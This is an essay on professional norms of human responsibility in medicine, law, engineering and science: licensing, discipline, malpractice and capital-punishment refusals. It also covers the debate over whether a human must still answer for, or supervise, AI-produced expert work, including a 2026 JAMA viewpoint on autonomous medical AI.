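# Professional and scientific norms of human responsibility, and whether they hold as AI spreads

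## What a profession controls and how it enforces its rules

Professional norms of human responsibility are the rules and customs that make a named person answerable for a piece of expert work, as a doctor is for a diagnosis, a lawyer for a court filing, an engineer for a design, or a scientist for a published result. Some are statutes, some are clauses in an ethics code, and some rest on little more than colleagues' opinions. They developed when only a trained person could do the work. AI software can now read scans, draft briefs, run structural calculations and write up experiments, so the people who run medicine, law, engineering and research have to decide whether a human must still answer for work that no human did.

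A profession, in the narrow sense, is an occupation that controls who may do its work and judges its own members' conduct. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, describe this in terms of the labour market, where members of the occupation, rather than consumers or employers, control how to define, perform and evaluate the work. Software development doesn't meet this definition, however skilled developers are, because no body of fellow developers can forbid one of them to write code. Muzio and his co-authors also warn that this model is Anglo-American. In France the state kept knowledge-based services largely in its own hands, and in China even doctors remain in effect state functionaries. The mechanism is clearest in the United States, where professions do much of their own policing.

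### Jurisdiction

The members of a profession control a set of tasks that the profession claims as its own. The sociologist Andrew Abbott calls this set a jurisdiction in *The System of Professions* (1988), the standard account of what professions control. For Abbott, the core of professional work runs from diagnosis through inference to treatment. Diagnosis fits a client's trouble into a category the profession recognizes, as when a doctor classifies a shadow on a scan as a probable carcinoma or a lawyer classifies a quarrel between neighbours as a trespass. Treatment is the remedy. Inference is the reasoning in between, which a professional needs when the category does not settle the remedy, for example because the patient with the carcinoma also has a weak heart.

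A profession's jurisdiction is most vulnerable at inference, the step from diagnosis to treatment. If that step follows a recipe, lower-paid workers can follow it too. A review also titled *The system of professions* cites Abbott's example of library cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, which passed to clerical staff after librarians codified it. On Abbott's theory, abstraction protects a profession from this. The review quotes him as saying that "only professions expand their cognitive domain by using abstract knowledge to annex new areas". Psychotherapists took over troubles that people used to bring to the clergy, while lawyers and accountants settled their competing claims. The reviewer's reservation is that the theory has so many variables, and no formula for weighting them, that it can be used to predict where a contest will break out but not who will win. This reservation applies with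 some force to AI.

Professions claim control over tasks in law, in public opinion, and in the workplace. They ask legislatures and courts to reserve tasks for them, and they try to make it seem obvious to the public that, for example, a sick person ought to see a doctor. In a busy workplace, however, a nurse or paralegal often does the task regardless of the statute. AI tends to enter through the workplace, some time before any legislature takes an interest.

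The law enforces a profession's claim through the offence of unauthorized practice, which means doing work reserved for licence holders. *Florida Board*, in the trade magazine Engineering News-Record (ENR), reports a recent allegation by the state's engineering board that a man with no engineering degree used his dead father's credentials and seal to sign off building inspections, including one for a nine-storey building in Miami Beach. The offence would be practising without a licence, whether or not the inspections were sound. By the same principle, accuracy alone may not be enough to open a reserved task to software.

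The boundary of a profession does move, though. Washington State licenses two kinds of non-lawyer to do limited legal work. The state bar association reported 704 limited practice officers and 70 limited licence legal technicians at the end of 2025, with 20 grievances against the two groups that year and one suspension (WSBA, 2026). Each licence has its own conduct rules and disciplinary procedure, so these non-lawyers face the same sort of discipline as lawyers.

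### Codes and licences

An ethics code is a written list of duties, and its force depends on who adopts it. *After the Complaint* (2026), published in The Practice by Harvard Law School's centre on the legal profession, explains that the American Bar Association drafts model rules for lawyers and the states generally adopt some variation of them. A lawyer who breaks an adopted rule can lose the right to practise. In medicine, the American Medical Association writes a code and defines which humans count as qualified for billing purposes, but each state's Medical Practice Act is the binding text. *About Physician Discipline*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards, lists neglecting a patient, fraud, inadequate records and failing to meet the accepted standard of care as examples of what these acts treat as unprofessional conduct. Such rules can cover a doctor who approves an AI's mistake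 without checking it properly, even if they don't mention AI.

A licence gives its holder legal authority to work in an occupation, while a certification shows only that the holder has the knowledge or skill for a job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes this distinction in a note to *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, which also says that government agencies award licences and non-governmental bodies issue certifications. People use the two words interchangeably, so a credential's name can be misleading. BLS counts a teacher's state "certification" as a licence because the state issues it and the law requires it for many teaching jobs.

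To become a licensed engineer, a candidate usually sits a Fundamentals exam around graduation, works for at least four years, and then sits a Principles and Practice exam in a specialism. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) sets both exams. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports that 57,902 people took the first exam in the year to September 2025, and that 61 percent of first-time candidates passed the second one in structural civil engineering. The licence certifies competence as well as granting permission to practise, and it takes years to earn, which is one reason its holders defend it.

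The share of a profession that holds a licence varies widely. In the BLS figures for 2025, 71.3 percent of healthcare practitioners and technical workers held one, compared with 59.8 percent of people in legal occupations and 19.1 percent in architecture and engineering. The first two groups are broad (the legal one includes paralegals), and nearly all doctors who treat patients and lawyers who represent clients are licensed, since practising without a licence is an offence. NCEES counts just over a million American engineering licences, but an engineer licensed in five states is counted five times, so the 537,991 licences that engineers hold in their home state are a better guide to the number of people. Most engineers without a licence work under exemptions for certain employers and kinds of work. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants these exemptions abolished for anyone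 in responsible charge, meaning direct control and personal supervision, of engineering that could affect public safety (*Licensure Exemptions*, 2023).

Nobody needs a state licence to run an experiment or publish a paper. BLS reports that 21.6 percent of workers in the life, physical and social sciences hold a licence, but that presumably reflects groups such as psychologists who treat patients. *Ajurisdiction*, an article on sociology as a discipline, uses Abbott's vocabulary to describe this kind of condition and defines its title as the absence of professional responsibility. That seems too strong for science as a whole, where journals have authorship rules and universities and funders have codes of conduct. But a scientist answers to whichever of these bodies is involved, and none of them can end a career alone.

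### From complaint to penalty

Peer sanction is punishment by fellow members, ranging from loss of reputation to retraction of a paper or loss of a licence. In medicine it starts when a patient, a hospital, another doctor or a government agency sends a complaint or report to the state medical board. The board investigates and, if the matter is serious, holds a hearing at which the doctor has a right to due process. It then issues an order, which can impose a fine, compulsory education, conditions or restrictions on the licence, a reprimand, probation, suspension or revocation (Federation of State Medical Boards). If patients face immediate harm, the board can suspend the licence before it investigates. In North Carolina the case usually becomes public when the board issues formal charges or signs a negotiated settlement, called a consent order, with the doctor (North Carolina Medical Board).

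The North Carolina Medical Board investigated a doctor after the state health department reported that the doctor was among the state's top opioid prescribers. An independent expert read the records of seven of the doctor's patients for the board and found the treatment below the standard of care in all seven, with long-term prescribing by phone and largely repetitive notes. The board issued a reprimand and ordered the doctor to stop prescribing most controlled drugs within 60 days (*NCMB Adverse Actions Report*, 2025). It could use the same method, having an expert read the file and ask what a competent doctor would have done, to judge a doctor who had signed seven AI-written reports without looking at the scans.

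Lawyers face a similar process, but a larger share of complaints is screened out at the start. Massachusetts processed 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5 percent of them for formal investigation, according to The Practice. If investigators find evidence of misconduct that merits discipline, a committee of two lawyers and one layperson hears the case. In Mississippi, a judge and two lawyers hear cases that could end in suspension or disbarment, while a committee handles lighter penalties, from an informal admonition to a public reprimand. Engineering boards often settle cases. In the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Settlement Stipulation* (2026), an administrative complaint is followed by agreed facts and then a final order that incorporates the agreement.

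Members of the profession hold most of the seats on these bodies. Of the 623 seats on American engineering and surveying boards, 97 are for members of the public, according to NCEES. There is a good argument for having professionals in the majority, since it takes an engineer to judge a load calculation. But it also means that the people who would rule on an engineer's use of AI are largely engineers who may use it themselves.

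Professional regulators do not punish very often. *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*, from the insurer Lawyers Mutual, summarizes ABA figures for 2018 that show 83,073 complaints, 2,872 lawyers publicly disciplined and 631 disbarred. Many complaints are about unreturned phone calls, so the ratio proves less than it seems to. Older data on doctors are stronger evidence. The consumer group Public Citizen (2011) looked at 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their right to work there, and found that state boards had taken no licensing action against 55 percent of them. A hospital may have reasons that would not support a board case, and the data are fifteen years old. Still, the hospitals had judged these doctors unsafe or unfit for some part of their work, and the boards had the power to stop them from practicing elsewhere.

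Research has no licensing board, so a complaint goes to the journal's editor or to the author's university. The editor can publish a correction or a retraction, the university can discipline or dismiss the author, and a funder can refuse further grants. The US federal definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but excludes honest error. Recklessness can count as misconduct but ordinary carelessness may not, so it is unclear whether an author who never checked an AI-generated reference has committed misconduct.

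Malpractice liability is handled separately, through the civil courts. A patient or client who sues has to show that the professional owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and so caused harm. The standard of care is the skill and caution that a reasonably competent member of the profession would have shown in the same circumstances, and expert witnesses from that profession usually tell the jury what it was. FSMB cautions against treating a malpractice payment as proof of fault, because insurers sometimes settle without consulting the doctor, depending on the terms of the coverage. Some boards do, however, open an investigation once a doctor has had enough settlements.

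Because the standard follows what competent peers do, it can change as their practice changes. If most radiologists come to rely on a detection program, a patient's lawyer may ask why the defendant worked without one. By adopting a tool, a profession can thus make using it a duty without a vote or a change to its code.

### Four errors

Who answers for an AI error depends first on how much the system does alone. AI is assistive if a professional interprets its output before anyone makes a decision, and autonomous if its output takes effect without that interpretation. The same software for finding tumours in mammograms may be used either way. It is assistive if it marks a suspicious area and a radiologist then reads the image and writes the report. It is autonomous if it sends the patient a letter saying that her scan is clear when no radiologist has looked at it.

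Assistive systems differ in how much they let the doctor check. *Explainability matters* (2025), a theoretical paper on liability in health care, contrasts an "oracle" with an explainable "colleague" whose diagnosis the doctor can assess like any other colleague's advice. It considers shared liability only for the oracle. With the colleague, the doctor's exposure to liability depends on how well he or she can catch the system's errors, yet in the model the doctor does better by agreeing once the system is right at least half the time. This result comes from game theory, not court records, but it suggests that the threat of a lawsuit alone may not lead doctors to check the system's diagnosis carefully.

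On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot span of an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a Miami road and killed six people. The federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the probable cause was load and capacity calculation errors by the design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers (*Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*). A second firm had reviewed the design and missed the errors. The engineer Denney Pate had stamped the plans (ENR, *The Florida International University Tragedy*, 2019). In June 2022 the Florida Board of Professional Engineers accepted his voluntary relinquishment of his licence and his waiver of the right to reapply in Florida, in a notice that does not mention the bridge (Florida Board of Professional Engineers, 2022). The errors were human, but if a program had produced the same numbers, the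 plans would still have carried an engineer's stamp.

The table shows how the rules apply to one error in each community, assuming the AI assisted and a human put their name on the result.

| AI error | Who answers | To whom | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it | The radiologist, perhaps with the hospital or the software's maker | State medical board; civil court; hospital | Anything from compulsory education to revocation of the licence (FSMB); damages; loss of hospital privileges |
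| A brief cites a precedent that the software invented | The lawyer who signed the brief | The judge in the case; state disciplinary body; the client, through a malpractice suit | Fine from the judge; admonition, reprimand, suspension or disbarment (The Practice); damages |
| A load calculation is wrong and the design goes ahead | The engineer who sealed the plans, and the design firm | State engineering board; civil court | Reprimand or loss of the licence (Florida Board of Professional Engineers); damages |
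| A paper cites a study that does not exist | The authors | Journal editor; university; funder | Correction or retraction; discipline or dismissal; loss of grants |

If the AI is autonomous, the second column has fewer entries. A patient who got the automatic letter could still sue the hospital or the manufacturer, but a medical board has no licence to suspend when no doctor read the scan. It would have to pursue whoever decided to deploy the system, and its statute may not cover that person. Boards, bars and professional societies therefore have a reason to insist on a human signature. Their members also have a reason to accept a quick one, since a radiologist or a lawyer who signs for a machine's work can get through far more of it and may be able to charge for it all. It is unclear whether professions use their codes, licences and sanctions to resist automation, or make it legitimate through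 their members' signatures once those members profit from it.

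## The view that professional norms protect human judgment

The protective view is that professional norms keep human judgment in place, and should. Its most general defence comes from the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who was at first more critical of the professions. A reviewer of his earlier *Profession of Medicine* noted that he wondered whether expertise was becoming a mask for privilege and power. But in *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2001), he defended credentials and monopolies against the economists and populists who attacked them.

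The book compares three ways of organizing work. Consumers are in command in a free market, managers are in command in a bureaucracy, and under professionalism, Freidson argues, specialized workers control their own work. He had sketched how workers gain this control in *Theory and the Professions* (1989). Customers and executives want to give a task to whomever they please and judge the result by their own criteria. Members of an occupation can't prevent this by force, so they have to persuade the state to prevent it. They claim that outsiders can't do the work safely or evaluate it, and that members put clients ahead of income. Freidson concedes that professions rarely, if ever, live up to these claims, but he thinks a flawed profession is still a better custodian of specialized knowledge than a market or a management hierarchy.

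The law professor Frank Pasquale applied this line of thought to AI in his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). His first law is that robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them. In Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws*, Pasquale addresses his laws to the people who build robots, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws instructed the robots themselves. He told Commonweal that professions matter to him because, at their best, they "distribute power over a sector to labor", so that capital and politicians do not govern it alone. This is close to Freidson's third logic, but adds software firms to those who might take control.

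Pasquale also argues from what professionals can do. *Humanizing Automation* (2021), a review of his book, contrasts his first law with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. It replies that radiologists do much more than search for tumours. That may be true, but this argument weakens a little as models improve. The argument from accountability is stronger because it would still apply if the software were more accurate than the doctor.

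### The argument by premise

Put together, Freidson's and Pasquale's reasons support an argument of this form:

1. A person affected by an expert decision needs someone who can be questioned about it and punished if they made it badly.
2. Software cannot be that someone.
3. A professional owes the client duties that an employer cannot cancel.
4. A licence gives the professional the power to refuse.
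5. So a norm that a professional must answer for each decision keeps authority over those decisions with humans.

A patient whose radiologist dismissed a shadow that turned out to be a tumour can ask him what he saw and why he discounted it, and so can a medical board or a court. His answers may show that the decision was reasonable, or give the patient grounds to contest it. Knowing he may have to answer also gives him a reason to look carefully, and if he is incompetent, the board can protect other patients by stopping him from practising.

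Software can now produce reasons too, often fluent ones, and its maker can correct or withdraw it. But it has no licence, savings or reputation to lose, so the threat of losing them cannot make it more careful. Some critics doubt that such differences decide much. According to University of Notre Dame lecture slides on Pasquale's book, robots may be embedded in society differently from humans, but humans also differ from one another in this way, and this doesn't settle which roles people should entrust to robots. A defender of the protective view can agree that people have to choose, and say they should leave serious decisions with someone they can hold to account.

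On this view, professionals have duties that their employers can't waive. A hospital can tell a radiologist to read scans faster, but it can't release him from the standard of care, because the patient can still sue him and the medical board can discipline him. A salesman has no comparable obligation to the customer when his manager changes the returns policy.

Freidson gives a reason for caution. He cites a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, which found that lawyers at large, prestigious firms had less power over their corporate clients than neighbourhood lawyers had over individuals and small businesses. Wealthy, organized clients can dictate much of the work. He also says that the third parties who pay patients' bills have deliberately designed payment rules to exploit doctors' commercial incentives. Professionals can therefore still owe a duty in law but have little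 room to act on it.

Professionals' power to refuse depends on rules against unauthorized practice. An employer who dismisses a software developer for refusing a task can give it to anyone, but a hospital that dismisses a doctor for refusing must find another doctor, who is subject to the same code and the same board. If enough doctors refuse, the work stops. Without the point about these rules, the argument would show only that professionals have obligations, not that they have any influence.

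### Doctors and executions

Capital punishment is a good test of whether professionals can refuse, because state governments have wanted doctors to do things that the doctors' own code forbids. The American Medical Association (AMA) first issued its policy against taking part in executions in 1980, and it takes no position on the death penalty itself (American Medical News, 2004). The AMA's current opinion, *Capital Punishment*, bars doctors from prescribing or administering the drugs, choosing injection sites, monitoring vital signs, giving technical advice, or attending as a physician. Doctors may certify death once someone else has declared it, and may relieve a prisoner's acute suffering before the execution.

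Not every doctor accepts the ban on taking part in executions. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection and Physicians* gives both sides. Supporters of the ban argue that doctors' ethical duties apply whenever they use medical skill, whether or not the law calls the act medicine. Some doctors who have taken part reply that they were preventing needless pain. This reply is awkward for defenders of the ban, and a similar problem arises in the debate over AI, where a professional's refusal to work with a machine may also leave the person affected worse off.

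California had scheduled Michael Morales's execution for 12:01 a.m. on 21 February 2006. The state used a sedative, a paralytic, and then potassium chloride to stop the heart. Morales's lawyers argued that a prisoner who was still conscious when the second and third drugs went in would suffer terribly, and pointed to state records suggesting that at least six people might have been conscious. On 14 February Judge Jeremy Fogel told the state either to address the problem in the protocol or to have medical experts verify that Morales was unconscious, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. California first proposed that the warden of San Quentin prison, who had no medical background, do the checking, but the judge rejected the idea (Human Rights Watch). The state then found two willing anesthesiologists.

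The doctors withdrew hours before the execution. In a statement read by a prison spokesman, they cited an appeals court opinion that raised the possibility that they would have to intervene personally (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2006). They had agreed to observe, and called what the state was now asking of them "ethically unacceptable". Officials could not find a doctor, nurse or other licensed person to inject a fatal dose of barbiturate, and called off the execution (Associated Press, *California delays execution*). California has not scheduled another since, though the doctors' withdrawal is not the only reason. Judge Fogel found serious problems with the protocol in December 2006, and Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium in 2019.

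The episode is strong evidence that refusal can work. Two doctors whose names the public did not know stopped a state from carrying out a death sentence that night, and no other licensed person would step in. But their refusal had this effect only because a federal judge had insisted on someone with medical training instead of accepting the warden. The AMA's code forbids monitoring vital signs and attending as a physician, yet it had not kept either doctor from agreeing to a role that included both. They left when the job became something they personally could not bring themselves to do, and by then the state had too little time to find anyone else.

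North Carolina's medical board tried to make refusal a rule for the whole profession. In April 2006, a federal judge had allowed an execution there after the state promised that a nurse and a doctor would monitor the prisoner's consciousness. In January 2007, the board announced that it would not discipline doctors merely for being present at an execution, which state law required, but might discipline those who did something to facilitate one. According to American Medical News (2009), it was the only medical board in the country to make a breach of the AMA's opinion punishable.

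The effect was immediate. The warden of Central Prison swore that every doctor he had approached, including the corrections department's own employees, refused to be involved or even to attend, which went further than the board had asked. A court cancelled Allen Holman's execution, due on 9 March 2007, because the state had no doctor for it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

The state sued the board and won. In *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board* (2009), the state's Supreme Court ruled four to three that a statute requiring a physician to be "present" at executions meant present in a professional capacity, so the board could not discipline doctors solely for taking part. The majority wrote that allowing such discipline "would elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly". The three dissenters thought the board had stayed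 within its powers, because the legislature had authorized it to punish breaches of "the ethics of the medical profession" and the board had expressly permitted doctors to attend.

The majority's reasoning fits Freidson's account of where professional power comes from. If a profession has only the power that the state lends it, the state can take some back. The ruling did not oblige any doctor to help with an execution, and the board said that its ethical view had not changed (Orendain, 2009). But doctors lost a form of protection. The state had alleged in its complaint that doctors had to choose between jeopardizing their jobs and risking discipline from the board. Before the ruling, a reluctant prison doctor could tell the warden that she might lose her licence if she helped. Afterwards she could still refuse, but only by telling her employer that she herself objected.

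Legislators then went further than the court. A 2013 statute, *Health care professional assistance*, extends the bar on discipline to nurses, pharmacists and other licensed health professionals, and provides that an execution is not the practice of medicine. A legislature could likewise declare that some kind of automated diagnosis is not the practice of medicine, which would remove it from the profession's jurisdiction without anyone having to win the ethical argument. In 2025 the state passed *Iryna's Law*, which requires the corrections secretary to choose another method of execution if lethal injection is unconstitutional or otherwise unavailable. Officials can now turn to another method if doctors or drug manufacturers refuse to help.

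Even so, litigation had held up executions in North Carolina since 2006, Axios (2025) reported when the governor signed that law. The doctors' refusal was one of several causes. The UNC School of Government describes separate challenges to lethal injection itself and to how state officials had approved the new protocol.

These cases probably make the protective view look stronger than it is. Executions are rare and public, the AMA had opposed doctors' involvement for decades, and hardly any doctor's income depended on them. A radiologist who refuses to sign for a machine's reading will usually do so in private, over one scan among many, and may be paid less for refusing. If a state could work around doctors who were this united, a hospital should find it easier to work around doctors who are divided and stand to gain by signing.

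### Could developers and insurers answer instead?

The main objection to the accountability argument is that the human who answers for a decision doesn't have to be the one who makes it. Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the patient could sue the developer, which will normally have more money than a radiologist. Lawyers could question the developer's engineers under oath. Its insurer would raise the premium if claims mounted, and might demand better testing before covering the product. When the developer fixes a fault, every later patient benefits, whereas disciplining one radiologist does little to prevent mistakes by others.

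This is a serious argument, and Pasquale accepts part of it. His fourth law, as listed by Issues in Science and Technology, is that AI systems should always indicate the identity of their creators, controllers and owners, which an injured patient would need to know to sue them. The protective view can accept that developers should be liable, but it has to show that their liability is not enough.

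One reason is that product liability requires an injury. The disciplinary statute that the North Carolina dissenters relied on lets the medical board punish a doctor for unprofessional conduct "irrespective of whether or not a patient is injured thereby". A doctor who approves scans without looking at them can therefore lose his licence before anyone is hurt. But if a program handles a scan badly and the patient happens to be healthy, the patient has nothing to sue over. A wrong answer is also not always a defect, since a program that errs in one case in a hundred may be working as its maker described.

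The developer is also in a different position because it sells to a hospital or an insurer, which may not want what the patient wants. The law review article *Medicine and Law as Model Professions* (2013) argues that professionalism is needed where private contract and government regulation both fail to protect people. Choosing a treatment is a plausible example. The encyclopedia entry *Profession and Professional Ethics* notes that a profession's own values never fully define the well-being of the people it serves. One patient will accept months of nausea for a small chance of a longer life and another won't, so there may be no correct output that a court could use to judge the product defective. A chatbot can ask the patient which she prefers, but unlike a doctor, who has at least some standing to insist on her preference when the hospital would rather do something cheaper, it has none.

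The reply works only if the professional uses that standing. A doctor who signs whatever the program produces gives the patient someone to punish, but no judgment beyond the software's, and the liability model in *Explainability matters* suggests that agreeing with the software can be the doctor's safest course. Experiments can measure whether human reviewers catch a system's errors. The reply is also weaker for narrow tasks in which patients all want the same thing and the software is measurably more accurate than the doctor. For a routine screening scan, software from a well-insured developer might serve the patient better than a tired radiologist, even though the radiologist could lose their licence over a mistake.

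## The view that the norms protect incomes and should give way to better tools

Supporters of the self-interest view often make two claims together. The first is that professional norms protect members' incomes, so a profession will insist on a human wherever a human gets paid. The second is that the norms should give way when a tool does the work better or reaches people who now get no help. Neither claim implies the other. Doctors might write a rule to protect their fees and still save lives with it, and a rule they adopted purely for patients' sake could start to harm patients once software outperforms doctors. So evidence about motives can't settle whether to keep a rule, though it is a reason not to rely on the profession's own defense of it.

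### What licences do to wages and quality

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case against medical licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). State boards generally licensed only graduates of approved medical schools, and a council of the American Medical Association approved the schools. Friedman argued that this let doctors decide how many people could become doctors. In the 1930s, he reported, the council warned schools that they were admitting more students than they could properly train, and admissions soon fell. He argued that having fewer doctors meant higher fees and less care. He thought licensing also lowered the average quality of care, once the average included people who couldn't afford a doctor and went to someone untrained or to nobody. He proposed abolishing the licence but keeping certification, so that patients who wanted a qualified doctor could recognize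 one.

George Stigler generalized the point in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He held that industries seek out regulation and, as a rule, get it on terms that suit them. Among other things, an industry wants the state to give it control over who may enter and help with neighbouring products. Butter producers, in his example, want the government to suppress margarine, which people buy instead of butter, and encourage bread, which they buy to go with it. Similarly, a program that diagnoses patients by itself competes with doctors, while one that writes up their notes complements their work.

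The sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson reached a similar conclusion through history. *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) describes how doctors, lawyers and engineers in Britain and the United States tried to turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing, which she called the professional project. To sell an intangible service at a good price, they first had to make it uniform, and they did this by standardizing their training. On this account, a doctor can sincerely believe that only doctors should diagnose and still profit from that belief. Asking professionals about their motives is therefore a poor test, and economists have looked at pay instead.

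Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed American workers in 2008 and found that 29 percent needed a government licence for their job, against under 5 percent in the early 1950s. Licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than unlicensed workers with similar education and experience (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013). Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups that the survey didn't record, such as ambition. Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) instead compared the same occupations in states that license them and states that don't. They estimated that licensing raises wages by about 15 percent and cuts employment by about 29 percent. They also found that consumers valued the licensed service enough to offset roughly 80 percent of the higher price, but workers and consumers together were still worse off.

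That comparison can't include doctors, because every state licenses them. The most useful evidence for medicine comes from nurse practitioners, whom some states allow to prescribe independently and others only under a doctor's supervision. Kleiner and three colleagues (2016) found that doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less in the stricter states. In insurance claims, a routine check-up for a healthy child cost 3 to 16 percent more there. Infant mortality and malpractice premiums were no lower, though these are blunt measures of quality and could miss a subtler benefit. The supervision requirement is still the closest parallel in the licensing literature to a rule that a doctor must sign off on AI, and it raised doctors' pay without any improvement in quality that the researchers could detect.

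Other studies of quality mostly find the same. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) used the dental records of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth, though dentists there charged more. In a 2015 White House review, stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of twelve studies. Midwifery in the early twentieth century is an important exception. States that began to license midwives cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent, according to Anderson and colleagues (2020). Many midwives then had little formal training, so licensing presumably shut out some dangerous ones. Together, the studies support the descriptive claim about incomes fairly well. On quality, they suggest that restricting who may do a job helps most when the alternative is bad, so the quality of the AI matters a great deal.

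### The Susskinds' argument

Richard Susskind, a British adviser on legal technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, turned this kind of criticism into a forecast and a recommendation in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). They describe a "grand bargain" in which society gives professions a monopoly and trusts them to supply expertise that is up to date, reliable and affordable. They think the professions no longer keep their side of the bargain, since most people can't afford good legal, medical or financial advice.

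The Susskinds start from why professions exist. People have limited understanding and need practical expertise to deal with illness, disputes or taxes. When that expertise was held in experts' heads and in books that only experts could use, people had to go through an expert to get it. Computers can now store and apply some of it directly. The Susskinds expect work to move from bespoke craft through standard procedures to systems that people use themselves, so they see the professions as one way of giving people access to expertise and think a better way may replace them.

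Richard and Daniel Susskind warn against what they call the AI fallacy, the assumption that a machine can outperform an expert only by reasoning as the expert does. A program may read scans more accurately than a radiologist even if the radiologist is right that it doesn't understand them. When critics say people want a human touch, the Susskinds reply that these critics are comparing the machine with an ideal professional whom most people will never meet. They accept that society may want to keep some decisions for humans on moral grounds, such as whether to turn off a life-support machine.

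For the normative claim, they borrow John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. They think someone who might turn out to be either a poor patient or a rich surgeon would choose to spread expertise as widely and cheaply as possible. The argument is persuasive if expertise becomes common property, as they would prefer. But if a few companies own the systems, patients exchange the profession's monopoly for one that has no ethics code and no licence that can be revoked.

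### The JAMA viewpoint

In medicine, the most prominent recent statement of the claim that the norms should give way to better tools is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, published it in August 2026. Two of its authors are at the University of Pennsylvania: Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow. The other two have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

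Emanuel and his co-authors claim that large language models already rival or beat doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment, and managing some chronic diseases. They expect the gap to grow, because models are improving while doctors who rely on them lose skill. Based on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, they argue that once AI alone beats doctors alone, adding a doctor makes the results worse. They predict that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" cognitive medical workflows by 2030.

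The evidence that AI beats doctors at single tasks is uneven. In 159 simulated consultations, judges rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97 percent of cases, against 50 percent for doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 hard cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A randomized trial with real patients is more convincing but much narrower. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care (Medical Economics).

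The case against keeping a doctor in the loop is partly arithmetic, which Emanuel sketched for Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case in 1,000. A doctor who catches that error but wrongly overrules the AI in two other cases has added an error overall. If the AI is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases, a doctor who catches only half of those errors can wrongly overrule it 49 times and still do some good. The value of the doctor's review therefore depends on how accurate the AI is, and can turn negative even if the doctor gets no worse. But this calculation treats all errors as equal. A doctor who prevents one death but orders several needless blood tests is worth having, even though the AI alone would give more correct answers.

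Emanuel and his co-authors admit that most of their evidence is from simulations, that a few recent studies still found doctors equal or better, and that language models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven" for lack of real-world studies. Emanuel replied that missing rules on regulation, liability and payment are holding those studies back (Southwick). If he is right, the norm helps prevent the research that could show whether it is needed. That is a good reason to run supervised trials while keeping the supervision for now.

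Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given a tidy set of facts. But he compares replacing doctors to a hotel replacing its doorman with an automatic door and finding out only later what else the doorman did. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Wachter had also cited an Oxford study in which laypeople who described a case to an AI got much worse diagnoses than the AI produced from a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that those laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache". That is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't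 address Wachter's main point, which was about what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

The authors' interests became an issue at once. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing an early backer of OpenAI and his son. The physician Vinay Prasad, who thought the central claim entirely possible, said he hadn't seen doctors so angry since people started calling them "providers". Vinod Khosla himself disclosed in Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* that he invested in a start-up where doctors supervise AI assistants. Such a company would presumably save money if the law let it operate without the doctors. His interest is a reason to check which studies the viewpoint cites, but the AMA represents people whose incomes depend on the opposite answer, so discounting both sides for their interests doesn't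 favour either much.

### The AMA's reply

In the same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework for doctors, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," the AMA writes, and it names five responsibilities that it expects to last: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and training future doctors. AI can find patterns and produce information, but a doctor has to weigh competing risks and fit the decision to the patient's circumstances and goals. The AMA says patients will rely on doctors for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide.

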